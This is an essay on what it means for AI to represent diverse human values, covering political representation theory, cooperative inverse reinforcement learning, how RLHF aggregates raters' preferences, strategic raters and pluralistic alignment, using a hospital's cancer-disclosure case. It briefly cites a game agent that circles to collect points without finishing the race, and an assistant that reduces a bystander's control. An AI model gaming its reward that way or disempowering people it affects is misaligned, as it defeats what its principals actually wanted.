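# Representing diverse human values in AI, and whether alignment requires it

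## What it means to represent someone's values

An AI system is *aligned* when it acts as it should by some human standard, though people disagree about which standard and whose. Alignment is also the name of the research field that tries to build such systems. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the field's problem into two parts. The technical part is how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values or principles, if any, to build in. Gabriel argues that the parts are connected, because the way engineers build a system may limit the values they can put into it. For example, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, has a similar structure to utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much happiness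 as they can. It is less clear how to use reinforcement learning to build a system that respects rights.

People who use the same AI system often disagree about what is good or important, and a common proposal is that the system should represent their values better. "Represent" has at least five relevant meanings, and a system can represent someone's values in one sense but not in another.

A *principal* is a person or group on whose behalf a system should act. Even with a single principal, it is not obvious what the system should follow. Gabriel warns against literal obedience with the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and had his wish granted. Similarly, a program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another,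 which a person expresses through choices or statements. A *value* is a judgement about what is good, right or important, and a *value system* is a connected set of such judgements, which a person, group or tradition may hold.

Much of what chatbots have learned about human wishes came through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Human raters compare answers and pick those they like better, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the developers train the chatbot towards answers that this second model scores highly. This process records the raters' preferences but mostly not their reasons. Confusingly, researchers also use "values", only by analogy, for a system's objective functions, the quantities that training pushes it to maximise. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, uses the word this way in describing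 the alignment problem as bringing a system's "values" into line with the values of humanity.

### A hospital with two questions

Suppose a hospital group runs an AI assistant for patients, relatives and staff. A daughter writes that her father's doctors cannot cure his cancer and that he has not heard this yet. She asks whether they should tell him he is dying. Later, the group's managers ask the same assistant to write a single disclosure policy for the group's hospitals in several countries.

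Researchers already ask AI models questions like the daughter's. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) includes a test item about a 63-year-old with pancreatic cancer who feels sure of beating it by Christmas. New scans show the cancer is progressing rapidly, and the patient's spouse is waiting outside the room. The possible answers include withholding some details to maintain hope and disclosing everything immediately.

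Surveys can measure how people's values differ. For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995) interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Among European Americans, 69% thought a physician should tell a patient with incurable cancer that he or she will probably die, compared with 63% of African Americans, 48% of Mexican Americans and 35% of Korean Americans. Most Korean Americans (57%) wanted the family to decide about life support, while 65% of European Americans wanted the patient to decide. At least 90% of each group believed the family should be told the truth, so the disagreement was about whether to tell the patient.

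Respondents' reasons matter as much as the percentages. Blackhall told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that Mexican American respondents often thought a blunt prognosis would make patients die faster. Korean and Mexican American respondents also held that a family should lighten the patient's burden by sharing the decisions or taking them over. Suppose two families both want a prognosis kept from the patient, one because it believes bad news hastens death and the other because it believes relatives have a duty to bear that knowledge for the patient. Good evidence that honest prognoses do not shorten lives should lead the first family to reconsider, but it gives the second no reason to.

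People who share a culture can also disagree about how much a patient should be told. Ghoshal, Salins and colleagues (2019), in *To Tell or Not to Tell*, questioned 250 patients and 250 family caregivers at an Indian cancer hospital. They found that 72.8% of the patients wanted full disclosure of how long they could expect to live, while 8.8% of the caregivers wanted the patient to have it. Wanting to know doesn't necessarily mean wanting to decide, since about half of these patients thought that knowing the future course of the illness would make no difference to decisions, because the family made them. Kıraç Utku and Şengür (2025), in *Truth-Telling to Palliative Care Patients from the Relatives' Point of View*, surveyed 100 relatives in Türkiye, and 67% did not want the patient informed. The study did not survey patients, so we don't know what they would have answered. In Saudi Arabia,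 *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* found that 90.5% of participants favoured plainly disclosing a diagnosis, but 36.3% of patients, 25.3% of the general public and 6.7% of clinicians supported disclosing a bad prognosis.

Rules as well as attitudes complicate the managers' request. *Disclosure of terminal illness to patients and families* (Abdulhameed, Hammami and Mohamed) compared the codes that govern disclosure in 14 Islamic countries. Seven allowed doctors to conceal a terminal illness from the patient, five were silent, one required disclosure and one prohibited it. A hospital group working in both of the last two countries could not comply with both codes by following a single rule. Appealing to religion would not produce such a rule, because *Mapping potential cultural and religious tensions in end-of-life care for Muslim patients* (Muishout, Post and colleagues, 2026)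 found that readings of Islamic principles in such cases are diverse and depend on context.

### An accurate picture of what people value

In computer science, representing something means encoding it. In this sense, a system represents a person's values if it contains an accurate model of them. The test is whether the system can work out what the person would care about in a situation it has not encountered.

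Representing someone's values takes more than a list of likes and dislikes. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, point out that what people value depends on the concepts they use to make sense of a situation. They analysed inverse reinforcement learning, where a system observes a person's behaviour and infers what the person is trying to achieve, and showed that neglecting the person's concepts can lead to systematic errors about their values. For example, Ghoshal and colleagues describe Indian patients who are aware of their illness and accept that the family and the oncologist keep quiet about it. A model whose only categories are "informed" and "deceived" could not represent these patients accurately.

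Researchers disagree about how deep the model must go. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) applies the word "strong" only to systems that can understand and reason about people's intentions and the effects of their actions. Weak alignment produces answers that are statistically satisfying in common situations. The daughter's question is common enough to have a stock answer, but her father may not be a common case. Writing the values down does not help much more. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) uses the term "values-as-text" for principles such as "be helpful, harmless, and honest", which come with no explanation of what helpfulness involves or how it relates to harm. In the daughter's case, honesty and avoiding harm seem to conflict.

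One way to check a model's picture of people's values is to compare it with surveys. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) did this for moral attitudes and found that the models' picture was homogenised and rather liberal. It used models as old as GPT-2, so the method is now of more interest than the result.

A system can predict people's values accurately and still be used to treat them very badly. For example, a clinic could use a system that predicts, almost without error, which families will shield a parent from the prognosis, and then sell those families expensive and useless therapies. Nobody would call that system the families' representative, even though its model of their values is excellent.

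### Pitkin's four senses

The political meanings of the word are older. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four of them in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* entry explains each one, along with the standard that applies to it. The entry also reports Thomas Fossen's distinction between portraying something as something, as a picture does, and acting for people, as an elected member does. This distinction helps separate the political meanings from the ones used in computer science.

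*Formalistic* representation concerns the arrangements that put someone in the position of a representative and keep them answerable, in other words authorisation and accountability. A representative passes by holding the position legitimately and being open to sanction. Good conduct does not enter into it. A hospital board could adopt the assistant by a proper vote, name a manager who answers for it and keep the right to switch it off, and the assistant would pass even if it gave every family the same blunt script, whatever their values or interests. (The board has authorised it, of course, and the patients have not, so even this pass depends on who the represented are.)

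An official title does not always give an AI system formal authority. Albania's government has a "virtual minister", an AI system called Diella, and 39 opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul decrees linked to its appointment. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), the court refused in October 2026 on grounds of standing and jurisdiction, so the decrees stayed in force. It also stressed that the use of AI cannot transfer or replace public powers or accountability. According to the headline of Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026), the decrees create no new ministry. Human office-holders remain accountable, which seems right for AI systems generally. Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford entry discusses, separates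 accountability as punishment from accountability as explaining what one did. An assistant can generate reasons on request, but any punishment has to fall on the hospital or the developer.

*Symbolic* representation concerns what a representative means to the people represented, and the test is how far they accept that representative. If the assistant addresses elderly Korean patients with the right honorifics, under a name that a local community association chose, and families grow fond of it, it passes. But if it also advises silence in every Korean family, it fails the fathers who would want to know. The Stanford entry also covers Wendy Salkin's *informal representatives*, who speak for a group because an audience treats them as doing so, with or without the group's consent. A journalist who asks a chatbot what Korean Americans think about death and prints the reply as their view helps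 make the chatbot an informal representative.

*Descriptive* representation is resemblance, judged by its accuracy. Statistics has a similar idea, which Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace to the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer. He proposed in the 1890s that a well-chosen sample could serve as an "approximate miniature" of a population. Chasalow and Levy explain that no miniature can match the population on every variable at once, so somebody has to choose the variables, and that choice affects what the sample shows. A sample of Indian families that matched the country by region, religion and income would still mislead about prognosis if only caregivers had filled in the forms.

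An assistant can also match a group's views perfectly and still be useless to its members. If it advised disclosure to 35% of Korean American families, picked at random, and silence to the rest, it would reproduce the proportion that Blackhall and colleagues found, but chance would decide whether a given father heard the truth. A system can also represent people's views without their authorisation. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) presents a system that reconstructs differing political viewpoints from the public record of elected representatives. It requires no data from citizens, so they have no say in how it represents them.

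It can also be unclear what a system should represent. *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics* (1998) examined why Korean Americans in a survey opposed life-sustaining technology for themselves but favoured it in general. An interview with a 79-year-old respondent suggested that this was because families expect to do everything to keep a sick relative alive. Both answers were sincere, so a system that copies one contradicts the other. For whole populations, Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure that elicits it. Polls and AI summaries can offer what they call "reasonable representations", which respond to real changes in opinion but remain interpretations and can be wrong. Revel and Pénigaud would use these representations to help a public understand itself, not to make binding decisions,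 which counts against setting the managers' policy directly from a poll.

*Substantive* representation means acting on behalf of the people represented, and it succeeds if the results serve their interests. Some theorists define those interests as what people say they want, while others use an objective standard. A related dispute is whether a representative should be a *delegate*, who does what people say they want, or a *trustee*, who acts on their own judgment of what is best for those people. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies this dispute to AI.

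Blackhall and colleagues recommend that physicians ask patients whether they want to receive the information and make the decisions themselves, or prefer that their family do so. An assistant that always advised the daughter's doctors to ask this might serve most fathers well. But its advice would not match the range of views in any population, because it would give one answer where people give several. If the hospital had installed it without consulting any patients, it would also have no authority from them. Asking is not quite neutral either, because a patient learns something from being asked how much he wants to know, and relatives who think that only the family should hear the truth will object to the question.

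Pitkin adds a condition that makes the daughter's case even harder. A representative must promote people's interests in a way they do not object to, and their wishes must at least be "potentially there and potentially relevant". The father does not know about the silence, so he cannot object to it, and his lack of complaint is no evidence that it represents him.

### What "appropriately represents diverse values" leaves open

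Political representation, on almost any account, has seven components, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. The phrase "appropriately represents diverse values" supplies one of them, the thing represented, and that only roughly. "Appropriately" stands where a standard should be. For the hospital's assistant, the possible entries look like this:

| Component | The daughter's question | The managers' policy |
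|---|---|---|
| Who represents | The model, its developer or the hospital | The same, or the managers who sign the policy |
| Who is represented | The father, the daughter or the family as a unit | Patients, relatives, medical staff or whole publics |
| What is represented | His wishes, his interests, her judgement or a tradition's norms | Majority opinion, national codes or patients' interests |
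| The activity | Advising her or speaking up for him | Drafting a rule that staff must follow |
| The setting | A private conversation | Hospitals under several legal systems |
| The audience | The daughter | Managers, staff and regulators |
| What is left out | Whatever he has not told her | Dissenting minorities in each country |

What it means to represent someone's values depends largely on who is represented. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes one framework for health chatbots that treats the family as a decision-making unit. Under the American standard of patient autonomy, the patient decides. An assistant built on either would have largely decided how to answer the daughter before it learned anything about her father, and calling both "diverse values" does not help it choose between them.

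A representation of people's values also needs a date, because values change. A Catholic Health Association article on care across cultures cites a 1961 survey in which 90% of the medical staff at an American university hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. An assistant that followed American medical opinion that year would have advised against telling them. Compassion in Dying's *Learning from Investigations into Peoples' Preferences for Disclosure of Information* summarises a more recent European survey, in which 77% of respondents in England said that they would always want to know if they had limited time left. A policy that copies present opinion will also become outdated, and it may slow changes in opinion if staff treat it as the final authority on what their patients believe.

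An assistant might represent values by setting out the whole range of reasonable views, answering from whichever perspective the daughter names, or giving each answer as often as some population would. Researchers on *pluralistic alignment* distinguish these as three kinds of pluralism, and each would give the daughter a different response.

A record of people's values always leaves something out, and the omission is easy to miss because the record doesn't show it. In the Indian study, some families prevented patients from taking part, and Ghoshal and colleagues suspect that these were the patients who had no information about their illness. A system that learned from the study would learn least about patients like the father. He is also absent from his daughter's conversation with the assistant, which has only her account of what he would want.

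## Learning the values of one person and of many

A system with incomplete information about someone's values can try to learn the rest by watching what that person does. More evidence makes the picture more accurate when the system serves one person whose wishes are consistent, but when it serves several people who want different things, even complete information about each of them may not determine what it should do.

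### One person with a hidden goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models mathematically how a robot can learn from one person. It responds to two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that adopted the goals it inferred as its own would watch someone get coffee and learn to want coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that people act efficiently, as if nobody were learning from them, which leaves no room for teaching. Someone who stops to point out where the spare beans are shows a robot more than someone who makes coffee quickly and silently.

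Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, on what both of them do, and on a parameter θ (theta) that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. The robot starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of θ. After each human action, it updates these probabilities according to how likely that action would be under each value of θ. The updated probabilities are its posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can act optimally using only the posterior and the current state, without storing the rest of the history.

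In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. The robot starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely. If it sees the human make two staples, it can rule out values of 1/3 and above. The remaining values average 1/6, and the robot's best plan is to act as if θ were 1/6. On that estimate, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

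If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, which can be a mistake. If the human's θ is 0.4, the mixed batch is worth 50, but 90 staples would have been worth 54. The robot loses those 4 points only because it doesn't know θ well enough, and another informative action could recover them.

A human who knows that the robot is learning can choose actions that teach it. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ = 0.49 and a staple is worth 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. But if making staples leads the robot to make 90 more, those are worth 45.9, while making one of each leads it to make a mixed batch worth 50. The human therefore gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn goals, where the robot learned more from demonstrations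 chosen to teach than from demonstrations that only did the task well.

Error can fall towards zero in this model because the robot falls short of the best action only through ignorance. For error to fall that far, the prior has to leave room for the truth, and people with importantly different goals have to behave differently at least some of the time. The robot also needs a reasonable idea of how goals lead to behaviour. In the simulations it did best when it expected the human to be somewhat unreliable. It learns nothing from behaviour it expects to be random, and if it expects perfection, it can't tell apart the many goals that would lead to the same path. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later relaxed the assumption that the human is rational and solved larger versions of the game. Better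 models or more evidence can reduce all of these learning problems.

### Two people and one policy

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem of groups with competing goals to future work. To see what changes with a group, suppose the hospital managers must choose a number *a* between 0 and 1 for how much of a prognosis doctors volunteer at a first meeting. Mina thinks 0.2 is right and Paul thinks 0.8 is. Mina's loss is (*a* − 0.2)² and Paul's is (*a* − 0.8)², so each minds a large departure much more than a small one. The system knows both formulas exactly.

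If the system gives their losses equal weight, it chooses 0.5 and each of them loses 0.09. If it gives Mina's loss a weight of 0.7 and Paul's 0.3, it chooses 0.38, and Mina loses 0.0324 while Paul loses 0.1764. In general, the best choice is the weighted average of 0.2 and 0.8, so every number between them is best under some weights. Knowing both people's preferences rules out some policies, such as 0.1, because both would prefer 0.2. But between 0.2 and 0.8, any change that helps one of them hurts the other.

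Data about Mina and Paul can't determine how much weight each person's losses should get. The system might observe that Paul gets angrier or would pay more to have his way, but somebody would still have to decide whether anger or money should count, and rich people can offer more money. The system could ask them both how to weigh their losses. If they agreed, the managers would have a good reason to use their answer. If they proposed different weights, the system would also need to decide how much weight to give each proposal.

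Some conflicts disappear if people don't have to share an answer. In private conversations the assistant could follow Mina's view with Mina and Paul's with Paul, and neither would lose anything. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally large groups that prefer different answers, each valuing its favourite at 1 and the other at 0. Any answer that everyone shares, even one drawn at random, yields an average of 1/2, while giving each group its favourite yields 1. They also developed an algorithm that learns answers for many overlapping groups at once, and tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. For each group, they divided the best average rating that a single shared choice could give it by the rating it actually got, so 1 would mean no loss. For the worst-served group this ratio was 1.08 with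 their algorithm and 1.28 with a method that serves everyone alike.

The managers can't use this solution because they need one policy. It doesn't fully work for the daughter either, since what the assistant tells her affects her father. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies such effects in simulated grid worlds, where an assistant that serves one user can reduce a bystander's control over what happens. The father is such a bystander, and even an answer perfectly personalised to his daughter could take a decision away from him.

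### What pooled comparisons reward

Developers who train a chatbot on many people's comparisons also decide how to combine them, often without meaning to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the raters' choices but isn't an input to the model that learns from them. The rater's identity is usually hidden context. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and most of its customers are well off. Most raters would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This change helps most students slightly but does serious harm to those who need the grant.

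The usual method gives each answer a single score *u*. It assumes that people pick answer *a* over answer *b* with probability e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)), a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. The formula predicts an even split when two scores are equal and a more lopsided one as the gap grows. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches the number raters gave it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the resulting scores rank the answers by average win rate. This is the order produced by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

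Suppose raters rank three replies to the daughter. Reply *x* advises her to tell her father plainly, *y* to ask him how much he wants to know, and *z* to tell only the family. Sixty percent rank them *x*, *y*, *z*, and 40% rank them *y*, *z*, *x*.

| Reply | Win rate against *x* | Against *y* | Against *z* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*: tell him | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| *y*: ask him | 0.40 | – | 1.00 | 0.70 |
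| *z*: tell the family | 0.40 | 0.00 | – | 0.20 |

Training rewards *y* most, although 60% of the raters prefer *x* to *y*. The scores imply the reverse, that about 58% of raters would choose *y* over *x*. A single scale can't reproduce all three win rates, and *y* beats *z* so often that it scores higher than *x*.

This result assumes that raters follow their rankings without mistakes and see every pair equally often, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that the model can give any answer any score. *x* would get the highest score if the developers never asked raters to compare *y* with *z*, or if they dropped *z* altogether. So the people who decide which answers to compare have some control over which one wins, even if they never change a rating. A high score doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will always give that answer, because developers usually also keep it close to how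 it behaved before this training.

*y* may well be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of the raters rank *x* last. Other voting rules would choose *x*. We can't tell from the rankings which reply would do people the most good on average, because they don't show how strongly anyone prefers one reply to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove with a small example that this problem is general. Suppose answer *a* is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, answer *b* is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Raters split evenly in both populations, so no method that uses only these comparisons can tell the two apart, even though *b* is better than *a* on average in the first and worse in the second.

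Repeated comparisons from one person can reveal how much they care, as long as their choices are somewhat random. A person who picks an answer 99 times out of 100 probably likes it much more than one who picks it 55 times. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that enough repetition would recover one person's utilities, up to a constant added to all of them. Pooling many people's comparisons loses much of this information, because a 60% win rate might mean that everyone mildly prefers an answer, or that 60% strongly prefer it and 40% just as strongly prefer the alternative. The paper describes standard training as fitting a "mythical user" to everyone's choices. Suppose each person gives one comparison, and someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. By the paper's formula, no training method can then guarantee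 more than about 40% of the best achievable average utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

That figure describes a worst case, and richer data would improve it. If people could report their utilities accurately, fitting scores to those reports would recover the average. But an average gives everyone equal weight, which the data about Mina and Paul could not justify.

### Disagreement treated as noise

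Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores rank answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. Random misreadings by tired raters might meet this condition, but disagreement about whether to tell a dying man the truth doesn't, because it concerns some answers much more than others.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise from signal in raters' disagreement. Inattention and unclear instructions produce noise, which better procedures can remove. When raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, their disagreement is signal, and developers should record and study it. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, argues that the field has instead mostly assembled datasets to minimise disagreement.

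Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined what such disagreement consists of in two collections of comparisons, one with four raters for each pair of answers and one with three to five. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, even excluding cases with only slight preferences. The released version of one collection had left out examples with high disagreement. In the samples of disputed pairs that the researchers read, most disputes came from differences in taste or from requests with more than one reasonable interpretation. Mistakes in the answers played a part in 14% of these disputes in one collection and 24% in the other.

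This is good evidence against treating disagreement between raters as error, but weaker evidence that their values differ. Raters disagreed most often about length, and people who disagree about how long an answer should be don't necessarily disagree about anything important. Both kinds of disagreement affect training in the same way, though. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed, so the scores used to train a chatbot don't distinguish a consensus from a narrow majority.

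Both groups of researchers suggest predicting a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons that mixed two instructions, one to prefer helpful answers and one to prefer harmless ones. In one version of their model, the answers themselves explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores on the separate sets, but only 53% on the mixture, so the model had detected the conflict without anyone labelling it. They then ranked answers by the low end of the range. This reduced how often the scores favoured a harmful reply to a manipulative prompt from 25% to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. The experiments used a 2023 model, and the conflict was between instructions rather than between people. If people disagreed, ranking by the low end would favour whoever disliked an answer most. That might be right for a dangerous request, but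 it would also let a small group veto answers that help everyone else.

### When people know the system is learning

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended CIRL to several humans. Each person has a private reward function, and the robot maximises some combination of these rewards, such as their sum or the reward of the worst-off person. The designers have to choose the combination, so the weights are an assumption.

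Learning the values of several people is harder than learning those of one. Fickinger and colleagues considered people who always demonstrate their favourite option. A robot can copy one such person's choice and lose nothing, but with several people its losses can keep growing for as long as it acts. For example, suppose one relative values telling the patient at 0.51, asking him at 0.49 and telling only the family at 0, while another values telling only the family at 0.51, asking him at 0.49 and telling him at 0. Neither ever demonstrates asking, so the robot doesn't find out that asking would give them a total of 0.98, while either favourite would give 0.51.

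People may also have a reason to mislead the robot. In CIRL, the human and the robot want the same thing, so deceiving the robot would be pointless. But suppose the managers' system averages the numbers Mina and Paul ask for. If Mina asks for 0 when she wants 0.2, the policy moves from 0.5 to 0.4. Her loss falls from 0.09 to 0.04, and Paul's rises to 0.16. Paul can then ask for 1, which brings the policy back to 0.5 but leaves the system with false information about both of them.

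Changing the formula doesn't necessarily help. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to cases where people care much more about what the robot does later than about their own demonstrations. Among methods that involve no chance, only those that let one person decide or allow just two outcomes give everyone a best strategy regardless of what others do. People can manipulate the Borda count this way too. In the example with three replies, *x* would overtake *y* if just over a third of the people who prefer *x* pretended to rank *y* last.

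Later that year, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, pointed to Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. In under 24 hours, pranksters taught it to post racist comments, partly by feeding it far more extreme material than ordinary users would. The paper proposes learning from actions that have real consequences for the people who take them, because faking a preference then leaves them worse off. In a small voting example with three people and three options, giving the demonstration as much weight as the robot's later action cut the share of cases open to manipulation from a third to a ninth. This approach suits a shared workplace robot better than a chatbot, because people paid to compare a chatbot's answers are seldom affected by the one they pick.

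*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic rater can ruin the results of an existing training method almost completely, for instance by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone else. It also confirms that making honesty the best strategy can greatly reduce welfare. With ten raters, any method that always does so may achieve no more than a tenth of the best possible average welfare. The paper's compromise uses medians. If three people want 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, the median is 0.6, and the person who wants 0.2 gains nothing by asking for 0. The full method removes most of the incentive to lie and approaches the best policy as raters and data increase, but only under restrictive assumptions about which policies are available.

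*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks for procedures that resist lying and also follow people's wishes when they all agree, including votes on separate issues and letting a randomly chosen person decide. A survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), covers several attempts to make truthful reporting worthwhile, though people may not lie even when they have an incentive to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that annotators become strategic once they understand the rule for combining their answers. But a paid rater who sees a few hundred pairs may have little idea what the rule is. Organised groups with a cause are more likely to find out.

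### One person can be divided too

One objection is that no real person resembles the human in CIRL. Sorensen writes that values differ within individuals as well as between them, and that an individual's values are not fully specified and can change. The father may want to know everything when he is with his doctor and nothing when he is alone at night, so Mina's and Paul's loss functions could both belong to him. A system that knew both functions perfectly would still need weights to combine them, just as it would if they belonged to two people.

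Siththaranjan and colleagues' definition of hidden context supports the objection, because it covers a rater's mood or the day of the week as well as the rater's identity. If one person ranked the three replies *x*, *y*, *z* on 60% of days and *y*, *z*, *x* on the others, training would again reward *y* most. The claim that error can fall towards zero therefore applies to a consistent principal, and a single principal may be inconsistent.

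The remaining difference is mainly one of authority. The father can be of two minds about his prognosis, but because it is his, he can settle the question if the doctor asks him, and he bears the consequences if he chooses badly. Mina can't settle Paul's side of their disagreement for him, and if the policy favours her, her gain doesn't make up for his loss. A decision between two people has to get its authority from something else, such as a fair procedure, an agreement or a good argument.

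Even this contrast has exceptions. A family that has always made decisions together may be able to settle a disagreement much as one person would, if its members really accept the arrangement. And one person can lack the authority to settle a conflict with a later self. Suppose the father says while healthy that he would never want to hear a fatal prognosis, then starts asking questions when he is ill. The assistant could have a complete record of what he wanted at both times, but his doctors would still have to decide whether the earlier instruction binds him.

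## The view that AI should reflect the range of values people hold

To combine several people's values into one answer, someone has to decide how much each person counts. Pluralistic alignment would reduce the need for such decisions by building systems that keep people's differences visible. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea much of its current form. Sorensen's dissertation describes it as alignment that takes differing values and perspectives into account and "treats them as legitimate". The quoted condition matters because a hospital could study families' beliefs about prognosis only to learn how to talk them out of those beliefs, which would not be pluralism.

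### Reasons for pluralism

Some of the reasons are practical. People want to adapt AI systems to their own purposes, and Sorensen and colleagues argue that this requires knowing which values a system can follow and how well. Developers also train one general-purpose system towards the average preferences of very different users, so a single score can hide how badly the system serves some of them. Sorensen and colleagues add that pluralism offers some protection against over-optimisation, where training pushes a score so high that the system gets worse at what the score was meant to measure.

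Other reasons concern AI's effects on society. Sorensen and colleagues cite research suggesting that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that unfairness grows when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. If every hospital in a city used the same assistant and it misjudged Korean families, those families couldn't get better advice by changing hospitals. Sorensen also worries about value capture, in which people gradually replace their own values with the simpler ones that an institution measures.

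The most philosophical reason is that training on averaged preferences seems to assume *value monism*, the view that all value comes down to one thing, which a system could safely maximise. *Value pluralism* is the view that there are several fundamental values and no common scale for them. Sorensen thinks pluralism fits the world better. But some of the tests that Sorensen and colleagues propose use a formula to combine several values into one score, which they admit is incompatible with the belief that values can't be traded off.

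Value pluralism is different from disagreement between people. Everyone could agree that honesty and mercy are separate values that sometimes conflict, and people could disagree bitterly about a question that has one right answer. A monist, who believes there is only one true value, can also support pluralistic alignment, either because she might be wrong about what that value is or because she thinks people are entitled to make their own mistakes about how to die. The case for pluralistic alignment is stronger if it rests on these more modest reasons, because it then doesn't depend on showing that there is more than one true value.

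### Three definitions

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to be pluralistic. One is Overton pluralism, in which the model gives every reasonable answer to a question, either as several answers or as one that covers them all. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it, and developers may add further restrictions, for instance for safety. They call the set of reasonable answers the Overton window, after the political science term for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

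A steerably pluralistic model takes a second input, an attribute such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular value. For every attribute in a chosen set, the model's answer must be consistent with that attribute or follow from it. A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as the members of a chosen population are.

Suppose 70% of a population thinks doctors should tell a patient that he is dying, and 30% thinks only his family should know.

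| Kind of pluralism | Condition | What the daughter gets | What the managers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Output is all of W(*x*) | One reply that explains both views | A memo setting out two policies |
| Steerable | Answer reflects *a*, for every *a* in A | Advice from the perspective she names | A draft from the perspective they name |
| Distributional | Each answer comes up as often as in G | "Tell him" with probability 0.7, "tell only the family" with probability 0.3 | One of the two policies, drawn at the same odds |

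Sorensen and colleagues suggest Overton pluralism for giving advice, steerable pluralism for customisation, and distributional pluralism for simulating a population or testing a survey before giving it to people.

### Where the definitions conflict

One model may not be able to satisfy every definition at once, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. A model that samples one short answer at the population's rates is perfectly distributional, but its reply to the daughter isn't Overton-pluralistic because it contains only one view. If she asked in five separate conversations, she would have an 83% chance of hearing both views, but few people would think to do that. An Overton-pluralistic model gives her both views every time, so it never gives either short answer alone and doesn't match the population's rates.

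Sampling also produces poor advice. If the father is a random member of this population, an answer sampled at 70 to 30 would match his own view 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always recommending disclosure would match it 70% of the time. Sampling gives a father in the minority some chance of getting an answer he agrees with, but asking him would be better than either.

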